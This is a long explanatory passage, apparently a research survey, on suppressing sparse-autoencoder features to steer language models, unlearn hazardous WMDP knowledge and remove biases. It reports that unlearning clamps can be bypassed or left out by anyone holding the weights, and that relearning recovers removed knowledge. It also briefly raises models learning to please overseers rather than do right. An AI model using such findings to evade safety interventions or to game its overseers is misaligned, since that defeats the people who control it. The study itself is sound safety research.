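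Later layers may also compensate for the suppression, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues reported that when they switched off one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. That experiment removed far more than a single SAE feature, so it doesn't show how much later layers make up for one missing feature. But it means that a small effect from zeroing a feature is weak evidence that the model wasn't using it. Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer in turn, which they call concept scrubbing. This would also remove information that later layers restore in linear form.

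### Single features that do matter

Zeroing one feature can still have a clear effect on a single prediction. In the prompt about John, the two features with the largest effects on "sad" are active in different places. The feature for wanting to be alone is active from the word "alone" onwards, and the feature for sadness is active on the words "John feels". Templeton and colleagues infer that the model has partly worked out John's feeling by the middle layer, and that later layers will further process what he said. If so, zeroing the sadness feature lowers the score for "sad", but the later layers still have what John said as evidence that he is sad.

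Completing another prompt, "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", takes more steps. Claude 3 Sonnet correctly completes it with "Sacramento". The researchers set each active feature to zero at each token position, one at a time, and measured how much the score for "Sacramento" fell relative to "Albany", the model's most likely alternative. The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.

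These are the facts a person would use to get from the player to the city. As a check, the researchers asked the model to name the biggest rival of Bryant's team (Boston). The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as expected if the model uses them only to find the state capital.

It would have been hard to find these features by looking for the most active ones. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt and the California feature the 97th. The researchers instead used a shortcut called attribution, which estimates the effect of zeroing each feature without actually doing it:

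attribution_i = f_i × (d_i · g)

The vector g is the gradient, which measures how fast the gap between the two words' scores changes as you move the activation in each direction. Suppose g is (0.5, 0.2) in the two-dimensional example. The attribution of "cat" is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and that of "happy" is 2 × (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.92. So zeroing "happy" should reduce the gap by nearly twice as much as zeroing "cat".

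Ablation requires a separate run of the model for every feature at every position, whereas one gradient is enough to estimate the effects of all of them. The estimate assumes that the later layers respond linearly, which they don't. Even so, across the two prompts, attribution had a correlation of about 0.81 with the measured effect of ablation, compared with only 0.12 for a feature's strength.

Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant prompt a somewhat cherry-picked example. With other prompts or comparison words, the method sometimes found features for trivia questions in general, or features that just tracked the input or output. The effects are also changes in the gap between two scores, and that gap can narrow without changing the model's answer.

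### Below zero

To visibly change what Claude wrote, the researchers set features well below zero. They gave it the Python session with the misspelt variable "rihgt", in which a function for adding two numbers fails. Normally, Claude continues with the error message Python would print. When they clamped the code-error feature at −5 times its maximum, Claude continued with 3, the answer the correct function would have given for 1 and 2.

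They then added a prompt for a new line of code to the end of the session. With the same clamp, Claude rewrote the function with "right" spelt correctly, followed by a new call to add 1 and 2. The researchers warn that this behaviour depends on the details of the prompt.

They also found a feature that is active on dialogue and on the idea of an assistant. When asked who it was, Claude normally said it was an AI made by Anthropic. When they set this feature to −2 times its maximum, Claude replied, "I am a person who is here to help you."

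Neither result is quite what you would expect if the concept were merely absent. A model with no notion of code errors might have produced any continuation, but Claude produced the output of a working program. An SAE's feature strengths are never negative on real text, so there is no natural example of what "minus five times code error" should mean. A negative setting may act as the concept's opposite, or it may push the model towards something unrelated.

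### What strong suppression breaks

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured what happens as steering gets stronger, using one feature, three features together, or a random direction. Most of their experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model from Alibaba. They steered by adding a fixed multiple of a feature's direction at every token. If the decoder direction has length 1, adding −500 times that direction has the same effect as clamping the feature to −500 on tokens where it is inactive, and a slightly weaker effect where it is active.

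One feature seemed to represent the disclaimers chatbots make about being an AI. The researchers asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" and collected 96 replies at each strength. For scale, the residual stream at this layer averages about 1,577 in length on their prompts.

| Multiple added | Replies with a disclaimer | Variety of words, relative to no steering | Replies without heavy repetition |
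|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 1 | 93% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 | 90% |
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 0.58 | 29% |

At −500 the text is nearly as good as before but keeps most of the disclaimers, while at −1,000 almost all the disclaimers are gone but little of the text is still fluent. A setting in between may work better, but the researchers didn't test one for this feature on these questions.

Simple automatic checks can miss this damage. The usual detector flags a reply only if it is extremely short, repeats one word at least six times in a row, or contains a long run of a single character. It flagged 10% of the replies at −1,000. Replies that keep repeating the same phrases pass easily, so the reliability of any claim that a suppressed model still writes normally depends on the test used.

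Suppression can also replace one habit with another, as it did with a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B. At a multiple of −200, the share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, and the text stayed about as varied as before. But every reply was written in the first person plural ("we"), compared with 6% without steering. At −400, only 3% of replies had a disclaimer, but the variety of words fell to 0.36 of its normal level.

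If a concept has several features, they can be suppressed together, but this can also damage unrelated answers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features in Qwen, for disclaimers, philosophy of mind and wonder, while the model answered requests for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre. The answers stayed intact when any one feature was suppressed at −500, but suppressing all three at −500 produced recipes with the right layout and meaningless codes in place of the content. One listed its main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+".

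Suppressing three features at once makes a larger change than suppressing one, so the researchers compared it with other changes of about the same size. Filler codes appeared in 7 of 72 replies with the three features suppressed, in 1 of 90 with only the philosophy feature suppressed twice as hard, and in 6 of 2,400 with changes in random directions. The researchers also suppressed five other sets of three features, chosen because they are active on everyday tasks. None of those 360 replies contained the codes, but the detector flagged between 8% and 54% of them for other faults. The choice of features seems to affect which faults appear more than whether any appear.

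Pushing Qwen in random directions reduced the variety of words by about a third, as much as the philosophy feature did at the same strength, so much of the damage may come from any push that large. The result was different on Llama 3.1 8B, where the researchers used an SAE trained on the chat model itself to suppress a feature associated with encyclopedic text about what AI can do. They again asked about soup, engines and tyres. Suppressing the feature cut the variety of words to 0.27 of its normal level, even though none of the requests had anything to do with AI, while random pushes of similar size left it at 0.90.

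## Can suppressing features remove what a model knows about a subject?

"Unlearning" means removing chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. The knowledge may be dangerous, private or under copyright. Retraining a large model without the text that contains it would work but costs far too much. Suppressing SAE features looks attractive because people can read the features' labels and see what they are about to remove.

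### Measuring what a model has forgotten

If suppression works, accuracy on questions about the target subject should fall to chance, which is 25% when there are four options. Accuracy on other subjects should stay the same, because a model that can't answer any questions would also fail the ones about the target. Many studies also measure the model's prediction error, or loss, on ordinary text, since a model can become worse at writing and still pick the right letter in a test.

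Most of the studies below take their target questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. To measure the model's other knowledge, the studies mostly use MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects.

### One feature and one question

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) set the pattern for this work in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*. They trained an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 9 of 18 in gemma-2b-it, a small Google chat model. The model answered 560 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions correctly, but some of those answers were bound to be lucky guesses. The researchers therefore kept only the 172 questions that it got right in all 24 orders of the four options. SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, later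 used the same filter for its unlearning score.

The filter isn't perfect. For 39 of the 172 questions, the model still chose the right option in every order when the researchers deleted the question and showed only the options. Some answers can be guessed from the options alone. For instance, the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions. If a model starts to fail on such a question, it may have lost a test-taking trick rather than any knowledge of biology.

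Feature 9163 activates on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Its activation reached 10.9 on the benchmark's text and 2.6 on ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues clamped the feature only on tokens where it was active, while the model answered a question whose correct answer was A.

| Feature 9163 clamped to | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: A keeps a probability above 0.99 |
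| 0 to −5 | Very little |
| −10 to −15 | A becomes less likely and C more likely |
| −18 to −20 | C has a probability above 0.99 |

Setting the feature to zero had no effect, for the reasons in the previous section. Clamping it to a negative value about twice the size of its highest strength worked. Loss on ordinary text hardly rose, and accuracy on unrelated questions didn't drop until the clamp went below −30.

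It is less clear that the model lost any knowledge. A model that had lost a fact would probably spread its probability across the four options, but this one put almost all of it on a wrong answer. When the researchers reordered the options, the clamp made the model wrong in 19 of the 24 orders, leaving five right answers, close to the six expected by chance. With other features and questions, the number of orders that flipped ranged from 2 to 24. A model that is wrong in only 2 orders plainly still has the answer, and one that is wrong in all 24 isn't choosing at random either. Farrell and colleagues note that destroying an answer is quite different from replacing it with another, and they weren't sure which is easier or more desirable.

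### Ten features against fine-tuning

A single feature covers only a few questions. To suppress the whole subject, the researchers switched to a newer model, gemma-2-2b-it, and a public SAE for layer 3. They discarded every feature active on more than about 1% of tokens in Wikipedia text, then ranked the rest by how often they were active on text from the subject. Clamping the top 10 features worked best, because clamping 20 or 50 raised the loss on ordinary text more.

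They compared this with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues had published with WMDP earlier in 2024. RMU fine-tunes the weights of a few layers so that the activations move far in a random direction on text about the target subject, but stay close to the original model's activations on ordinary text. It doesn't use an SAE, and nobody chooses or inspects any features.

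The SAE method and RMU could both reduce biology accuracy to similar levels. The SAE method increased loss on ordinary text less than RMU did, but it did more damage to performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions. The researchers concluded that either SAEs or the way people intervene with them would have to change a lot for the approach to succeed. RMU also changed how often gemma-2b-it answered "A", from 25% of the questions to 62%.

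### Would any direction have done?

In a clamp like this, the encoder determines which tokens to act on, and the decoder direction determines which way to push. Other researchers had suggested that RMU works partly by detecting the subject and then overwhelming the residual stream with a large vector. If SAE clamping works the same way, the features serve only to detect biology, and a large push in any direction would make the model fail.

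Farrell and colleagues tested whether the decoder direction matters. They still used the encoder to detect when a chosen feature was active, but clamped a randomly picked feature in its place. In gemma-2-2b-it, the random directions produced much less unlearning and more loss on ordinary text than the original ones, so the direction mattered. In gemma-2b-it, the random directions worked just as well.

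The control is needed because accuracy can fall whether the intervention targets biology or just disrupts the model. If the real direction works better than a random one, it probably captures something about biology. Otherwise, the researchers have only used the SAE to choose when to disrupt the model.

In *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, Seo and Kim (2026) ran a similar control on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model that writes by repeatedly filling in masked text. They adapted a method from *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025), which uses SAE features to guide changes to the weights. At each of three layers, they chose the 64 features most specific to cybersecurity text. They then fine-tuned the model to shrink its activations along those features' decoder directions. For comparison, they did the same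 with random directions.

| Directions suppressed at each layer | Cybersecurity accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| 64 random directions | 32.4% | 62.2% |
| 64 random SAE features | 30.2% | 61.7% |
| 64 chosen SAE features | 26.8% | 60.3% |

Random directions produced about two-thirds of the drop that the chosen features did, and reduced general knowledge less. The training also rewarded the model for keeping its MMLU answers, which probably helps even a random disruption look selective. Seo and Kim also asked the model 100 cybersecurity questions and let it write its own answers. About 90% of the replies were empty, whether the directions were chosen or random, so a model can score near 25% accuracy because it has stopped answering.

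### Deciding when to clamp

Two papers from early 2025 tried to reduce the side effects by clamping less often. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) worked with the base model gemma-2-2b. Their "clamp prime" clamps a chosen feature only when its activation exceeds a small threshold. Their "refusal clamp" is triggered when any of ten biology features exceeds the threshold, but it clamps a different feature, which Neuronpedia labels as related to refusal, to −500.

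| Method | WMDP biology | Selected MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Khoriaty and colleagues combine forgetting and retention into one score, on which the refusal clamp (0.82) and RMU (0.81) nearly tie. RMU did not harm the model's performance on the other subjects. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison slightly favours the clamps, because they chose the clamps' features by contrasting hazardous biology with safe biology, but gave RMU only general Wikipedia text as its example of what to keep.

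If the refusal feature is labelled correctly, clamping it to a large negative value should make the model less inclined to refuse. Instead, the model became unable to answer biology questions, and in a small test with prompts designed to draw out an answer, it wrote gibberish. The method worked, but it seems to detect biology and then disrupt the model's output rather than remove what the model knows about biology.

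Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, made the decision once for the whole prompt. Their method, dynamic SAE guardrails, works in four steps:

1. Measure each feature's average squared strength on target text and on ordinary text, and keep the features with the highest ratios. From these, choose the ones that are strongest on the target text, typically 10 to 20.
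2. For each ordinary text, count the share of tokens on which at least one chosen feature is active.
3. Set a threshold that 95% of the ordinary texts stay below.
4. If a new prompt exceeds the threshold, clamp all the chosen features to a large negative value on every token. Otherwise, leave the model alone.

Suppose the chosen features are active on fewer than 10% of tokens in 95% of ordinary texts, and the clamp is set to trigger only above that 10% threshold. A history question that mentions a disease in passing might reach 4%, so the model would answer it as usual, whereas a token-by-token clamp would have acted on those few tokens. A biology question at 40% would trigger the clamp on every token, including those where the features were inactive.

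Muhamed and colleagues tested this on gemma-2-2b-it, using the 522 biology questions that it answered correctly in every order of the answer choices. For each method, they reported the setting that lowered biology accuracy most while keeping at least 99% of the accuracy on other subjects. The guardrails left 29.6% of the biology answers correct, RMU left 50.0%, and the method of Farrell and colleagues left 59.2%. These results aren't comparable with those of Khoriaty and colleagues, because accuracy started at 100% here and at 58.6% there. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against ranking unlearning methods across papers for this reason.

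Most of the improvement seems to come from deciding from the whole prompt whether to clamp the features. Without a threshold for the whole prompt, strong clamps on the same kind of features also suppressed the biology answers, but they reduced accuracy on other subjects. Biology questions are also easy to tell apart from questions about history and geography. A harder test used a model that the researchers had trained on the Harry Potter books. The guardrails cut its score on questions about the books from 33.9 to 1.8, while its score on a fan-written encyclopedia about the same world stayed at about 36. But its tendency to repeat passages word for word fell by only about 45%.

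Muhamed and colleagues also picked 20 features just by searching Neuronpedia's descriptions for "Biology" or "Cybersecurity". The resulting guardrails still did better than RMU, although the researchers had to try several thresholds.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) takes a similar approach, redirecting activations away from the target while the model runs. In Zephyr-7B, this reduced cybersecurity accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. Any such method leaves the underlying model unchanged, so whenever the gate misses a question, the user gets the full answer.

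### Writing the suppression into the weights

A clamp is extra code that runs alongside the model. Khoriaty and colleagues note that anyone who has the weights can leave it out. A clamp can still be useful when a company runs the model on its own computers and users only send it text, but it is no use for a model whose weights are public.

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, used SAE features to change the model's weights instead. They picked features that are active much more often, and more strongly, on target text than on harmless text from the same field. They then fine-tuned the model with a three-part loss. The first part lowers the chosen features' strengths on the target text. The second keeps the activations on harmless text close to the original ones, and the third does the same for a few sentences about the field, so that the model can still write about it. The SAE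 is no longer needed after training.

These are the results for biology in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Model | WMDP biology | School and college biology | MMLU | Fluency (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

In Llama, CRISP removed more of the targeted knowledge than RMU and preserved more ordinary biology. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, RMU removed slightly more, but CRISP again preserved more. The differences were smaller for cybersecurity. Both methods reduced fluency, but CRISP reduced it less. When asked to continue a harmless sentence about biology, Llama produced repeated words after RMU but normal prose after CRISP.

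The training lowers the feature strengths that the SAE computes, but the model may still keep the knowledge. In the two-dimensional example, the SAE computes the strength of feature 1, "cat", from the activation (2.3, 1.6) using the encoder row (1, −0.75) and a bias of −0.1. If fine-tuning moved the activation to (2.3, 3), the value before the ReLU would be 2.3 − 2.25 − 0.1 = −0.05, and the feature would be off. But the activation's first entry would still be 2.3, and a later layer might use it to detect "cat". CRISP's loss also includes the average strength of all features, which discourages this change because "happy" would rise to 3.75. It can't rule out every other change that would turn the feature off while leaving the information in place. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that information may remain in the model, and they did not test whether anyone could extract it.

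### Narrow targets and better SAEs

Farrell and colleagues had hoped that larger SAEs with more specific features would help. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi tested this in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026). They trained four small models on biographies of invented authors, then tried to suppress one author at a time. They measured the result by dividing the added loss on questions about that author by the added loss on questions about the others.

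In GPT-2 Large, this ratio was 1.1 with 4,000 features, so the intervention raised the loss about equally for every author. With 64,000 features, the ratio rose to 5.5. It also rose in Llama 3.2 1B, from 3.1 to 6.1, but fell slightly in GPT-2 Small, from 2.3 to 2.0. No layer was consistently best. Better reconstruction may explain part of the rise. The researchers passed the SAE's reconstruction to the later layers without adding the error back, which adds loss for every author. If larger SAEs reconstruct better, this shared loss shrinks and the ratio goes up, even if the features are no more specific.

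These interventions also reduced the features towards zero, never below it, and still had an effect. But the researchers suppressed 50 to 500 features at a time, so this doesn't contradict the finding that zeroing a single feature is too weak.

Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) argue in *Neuralyzing the Trace* that ordinary SAE training is badly suited to narrow targets. A feature lowers the training loss more when it explains more of the variation in the activations, and facts about one person explain very little. In a Qwen model, the three main directions of variation in the background text had about 329 times as much energy (squared length) as the three main directions left in the target text after removing the background ones. Describing the background slightly better therefore lowers the loss more than adding a feature for one person.

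Their alternative, SCALPEL, adds a term to the loss. They rewrite each author's facts in many ways, and the term trains the SAE to give all these versions similar feature strengths that differ from those of other text. For the five most selective features per author, average strength was about 1.9 times as high on the target as on the background with a standard SAE, and 24.5 times as high with SCALPEL. In three small models, suppressing the standard SAE's features seriously damaged other knowledge, while SCALPEL was competitive with RMU. However, SCALPEL requires researchers to train an SAE for the targets they want to remove, so they can't look up a feature in a public set instead.

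### Damage next door

General tests can miss damage to a model's knowledge of subjects close to the target. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, had a language model write 100 expert-level but safe biology questions on topics that border on those in WMDP. Zephyr-7B answered 98% of them correctly before RMU and 47% after. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.7% to 57.6%, and its score on school and college biology from 72.0% to 69.2%.

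They did not test any SAE method, but their result makes the SAE scores harder to trust. When suppressing WMDP biology knowledge, Farrell and colleagues, Khoriaty and colleagues, and Muhamed and colleagues all checked for side effects with questions about history, geography, computer science and ageing. CRISP's test on school and college biology is stricter, but the damage from RMU barely showed up on this kind of test.

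In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) tested CRISP on neighbouring topics. They removed 18 everyday subjects, such as Harry Potter and the Second World War, from two models, then asked about similar subjects, such as other fantasy novels. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 43% of the open-ended questions about similar subjects after CRISP and 45% after RMU. It answered 76% correctly after a much milder change, which added noise to the starting vectors of a few words related to the target.

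### Hidden or gone?

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning, separate methods that aim to remove knowledge from methods that aim only to stop a model from showing it. They put RMU and SAE editing in the second group. They argue that suppression may be enough to keep a chatbot from giving dangerous answers, but that data-protection law may require removal. A run-time clamp clearly only suppresses knowledge, since Farrell and colleagues state that the original knowledge is still in the weights.

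Methods that change a model's weights have to be tested to see whether the knowledge is gone, and the simplest test is to ask the same questions in a different format. Suslik and colleagues put the same questions to Llama in two formats. After CRISP, it answered only 4.8% correctly when it had to write the answer itself, but 36.9% when it could choose from four options. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model could still recognise some facts that it no longer produced. A study that used only open-ended questions would have missed this.

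Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a stricter standard, under which the weights and the removed fact should share no information in the information-theoretic sense. For example, if a method has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the weights should look just as they would have if the true date had been 1949.

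Researchers use relearning to test whether an unlearning method has removed knowledge from a model. They take a set of facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply the method to all of them. Then they retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. The retraining can't have taught it the test answers, so if the model now gets them right, they must have still been in the weights after unlearning.

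For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training, retraining brought accuracy back to at least 88% of the level that the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for RMU and the two other methods tested. Later papers report similar results. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that RMU's accuracy on the target rose by 27 points after modest retraining, and *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found no well-known unlearning method that could prevent relearning. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about five common methods, including RMU. The TRIAGE paper also warns that a model may fail to recover only because unlearning has badly damaged the model overall.

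SAE methods have had fewer tests of this kind. Muhamed and colleagues retrained models on the WMDP biology questions themselves. With the guardrails switched on afterwards, accuracy still rose, but more slowly than it did for RMU. Because the retraining included the test answers, the experiment shows how well the guardrails block knowledge, old or new, but not whether the old knowledge had survived. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, restored 90 of 91 suppressed biology answers with the clamp still in place. Their search used the correct answers as its goal, so the result is better evidence that the clamp can be bypassed than that the knowledge survived.

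Using SAE features to edit a model's weights may remove knowledge more thoroughly. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) describes PISCES, a method that does this without fine-tuning. In a Gemma model, it left 14.3% of the original accuracy on the target concept. Retraining on related text that excluded the test answers brought accuracy back to 51.5%, compared with 85.4% for the next most effective method. In a Llama model, retraining brought accuracy back to 65.4%. So PISCES removed more knowledge than the other methods, but much of it remained.

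Suslik and colleagues think that earlier methods, including CRISP and RMU, miss part of the knowledge because they edit the MLP layers and ignore the table of starting vectors, where a word like "Hogwarts" already carries information about Harry Potter. With these methods, Llama's accuracy returned to between 70% and 76% after a short retraining on paragraphs about the target. It returned to only 35%, not far above chance, when the researchers removed the target's features from both the starting vectors and the MLP layers. They did this with matrix factorization, an older technique, because they found SAEs unsuitable for the starting vectors.

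## Can suppressing features remove a bias or a misleading cue?

A bias should be easier to remove than a body of knowledge. A model with a gender bias, for example, can keep its knowledge of what gender is and only has to stop using it in decisions where gender is irrelevant.

### A classifier that learned the wrong thing

Suppose you train a program to tell nurses from professors by their biographies, but every nurse in your training data is a woman and every professor is a man. The program can get every answer right by looking only at gender. Most remedies need extra labelled examples that separate the two, such as biographies of male nurses. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, proposed a method that doesn't, called SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They tested it on a very small language model, Pythia 70M, with a collection of professional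 biographies called Bias in Bios:

1. They trained a linear classifier on male professors and female nurses only. Its input is the language model's activation near the last layer, averaged over all the tokens in a biography.
2. They estimated how much zeroing each SAE feature would change the classifier's performance. This is the attribution shortcut described earlier, except that they averaged the gradient over ten points between zero and the feature's normal strength. They kept the 67 features with the largest effects, from SAEs at many places in the model.
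3. They read the texts that activated each feature and the tokens it made more or less likely, and judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the job. One was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted "husband" and "née", so they marked it for removal. Another was active on "RN" and "nurse", so they kept it.
4. They set the 55 features to zero.
5. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same one-sided data with the features still off.

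They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A classifier that ignores gender should match the gender stereotype (professor for men, nurse for women) about 50% of the time.

| Method | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
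| Classifier that sees only similarity to 20 job-related keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Because the four groups are the same size, the first two columns also let us work out the classifier's accuracy for people who fit the pattern and people who don't. The original classifier correctly classified 99.3% of male professors and female nurses, but only 24.5% of female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT, these figures were 92.5% and 84.5%.

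SHIFT did at least as well as removing the 55 features chosen using the balanced data, so human judgement was an adequate substitute for the missing labels. The researchers couldn't do the same with neurons, because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose which neurons to remove, the results were much worse.

The retraining result is the most convincing because gender still predicts the profession perfectly in the retraining data. If zeroing the features had left gender easy to read, the classifier could have learned to use it again, but after retraining its answers matched gender only 52% of the time.

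When the researchers later repeated the experiment with Gemma 2 2B, zeroing the features damaged the classifier more, and it identified only 76% of professions correctly. Retraining raised this to 95% without bringing the bias back. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen features had almost no effect in either model.

Setting a feature to zero was too weak to change a chat model's answer about biology. It works here because SHIFT removes dozens of features at once, and the researchers choose them by their estimated effect on this one decision. The classifier also applies a single linear formula to the activations and has only two possible answers, so the rest of the network has little opportunity to compensate.

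### Deleting "she" also works

The Alignment Forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that this test is too easy. Of the 55 features, 10 come from the SAE on the table of starting vectors, where the model has not yet processed any context. Zeroing only those 10 gave 85.6% accuracy, versus 88.5% for zeroing all 55. Zeroing only the other 45 gave 84%, and accuracy on the worst group fell to 58.5%.

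You can also remove the bias without an SAE. The post describes deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and training a classifier on the same one-sided data. A classifier trained on activations from an early layer of Pythia reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% on the worst group, as good as SHIFT with retraining. A classifier trained on another model's starting vectors, without using any of the model's layers, reached 92.7%.

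SHIFT's advantage over deleting words is that you don't need to know the cue in advance. Someone who reads the 67 features will soon notice that many are about gender. But anyone who looked at a few of these biographies would notice the gender cue too, so the experiment doesn't show how useful this advantage is.

Marks and colleagues have a harder case in mind. When people train a model by rewarding answers they approve of, "do what is right" and "do what the overseer approves of" may fit the training data equally well, and no list of words separates the two. The post's authors knew of no study that had tried SHIFT on such a pair, and suggested starting with reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training.

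*SteerRM* (2026) applies feature suppression to reward models that favour certain formatting. The method creates pairs of responses that differ in format or style, finds the SAE features related to the difference, and suppresses them while the reward model runs, with no retraining. This is closer to a practical use, although formatting is still a cue that anyone can see.

### From one experiment to a benchmark

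SHIFT can also be used to compare SAEs. If an SAE separates gender from profession well, zeroing a few of its features should remove the bias and leave the rest of the classifier working. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned this into a score called spurious correlation removal, or SCR:

SCR = (accuracy after zeroing − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

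A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means zeroing the features worked as well as training on unbiased data. The first SHIFT result would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

To avoid needing a person for every SAE, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge which features were relevant. They also tried a version with no judge, which trains a second classifier to detect the misleading cue and ranks the features by their effect on it:

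effect = (decoder direction · classifier weights) × (average strength with the cue − average strength without it)

The second factor removes features that are active just as often without the cue. Scores with and without the judge's filter correlated at 0.81, so the version without the filter seems a reasonable substitute.

SCR needs data with two labels that can be made to coincide. The same paper introduced targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which works with any set of categories. For each category, such as "dentist" or "architect", researchers train a classifier and find the features that matter most to it. They zero those features and measure how much each classifier's accuracy falls. The score is the average fall for the targeted classifiers minus the average fall for the others. If removing the "dentist" features lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 25 percentage points and the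 others' by 2 on average, that category contributes 0.23.

Both tests use zero ablation because it removes a concept's influence only if the chosen features cover all of it. A strong negative clamp can remove that influence even when the features miss part of the concept. A high score under zero ablation is therefore better evidence that the SAE concentrates the concept in the chosen features.

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran SCR and TPP, two of the benchmark's eight tests, on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. For SCR, they used four pairs of professions with gender as the false cue, and four pairs of Amazon product categories with review sentiment as the false cue. They zeroed 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 500 features and mostly reported the results for 20, which a person could still check by hand. The ranking of the designs was similar from 5 to 50 features but did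 not hold at 500.

Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad features first and narrower ones later, did best on SCR for Gemma 2 2B at the usual levels of sparsity, despite slightly worse reconstructions than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Ordinary ReLU SAEs did worst. The Matryoshka advantage disappeared in the much smaller Pythia 160M, perhaps because that model represents professions and demographic groups less well.

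For most designs, SCR scores got worse as the SAE grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. The researchers suspect feature splitting, since zeroing 20 narrow features may leave much of a broad concept in place. But for most designs the decline persisted when they zeroed more features, so absorption may also be involved. The public Gemma Scope SAEs, with up to a million features, showed the same decline. A smaller SAE may therefore be better for removing a broad concept, although the study of invented authors in the previous section mostly found larger ones better for narrow targets.

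TPP scores are harder to interpret. They were highest for SAEs with more than 400 active features per token, well above the usual range of 20 to 200. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised Pythia model scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the finished model, but much lower on SCR. The researchers point out that classifiers on the random model start from lower accuracy, which makes TPP scores hard to compare between models.

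Both tests measure whether a linear classifier at one layer stops relying on a concept. Neither runs the language model's later layers, so they don't show whether a chatbot would write differently.

### Steering Claude's biases

In October 2024, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* tested whether steering features could reduce bias in a general model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers chose 29 features from the model's largest SAE, including features for ageism, gender roles, racism, left-wing politics, neutrality and Asian food (Durmus and colleagues, *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, 2024). They steered one feature at a time, adding a multiple of its direction at nine strengths from −20 to 20.

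General ability, as measured by MMLU and the biomedical test PubMedQA, held up at strengths between −5 and 5 for all 29 features. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply. In one example from the appendix, Claude was asked to complete a sentence about a nurse with the "gender bias awareness" feature at a strength of 12. It ignored the sentence and wrote about the shortage of men in elementary teaching.

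The researchers measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about nine kinds of social bias, including age, disability and religion. They also asked Claude for its choices on abortion and immigration. They sampled only ten answers per question, so small differences may be noise.

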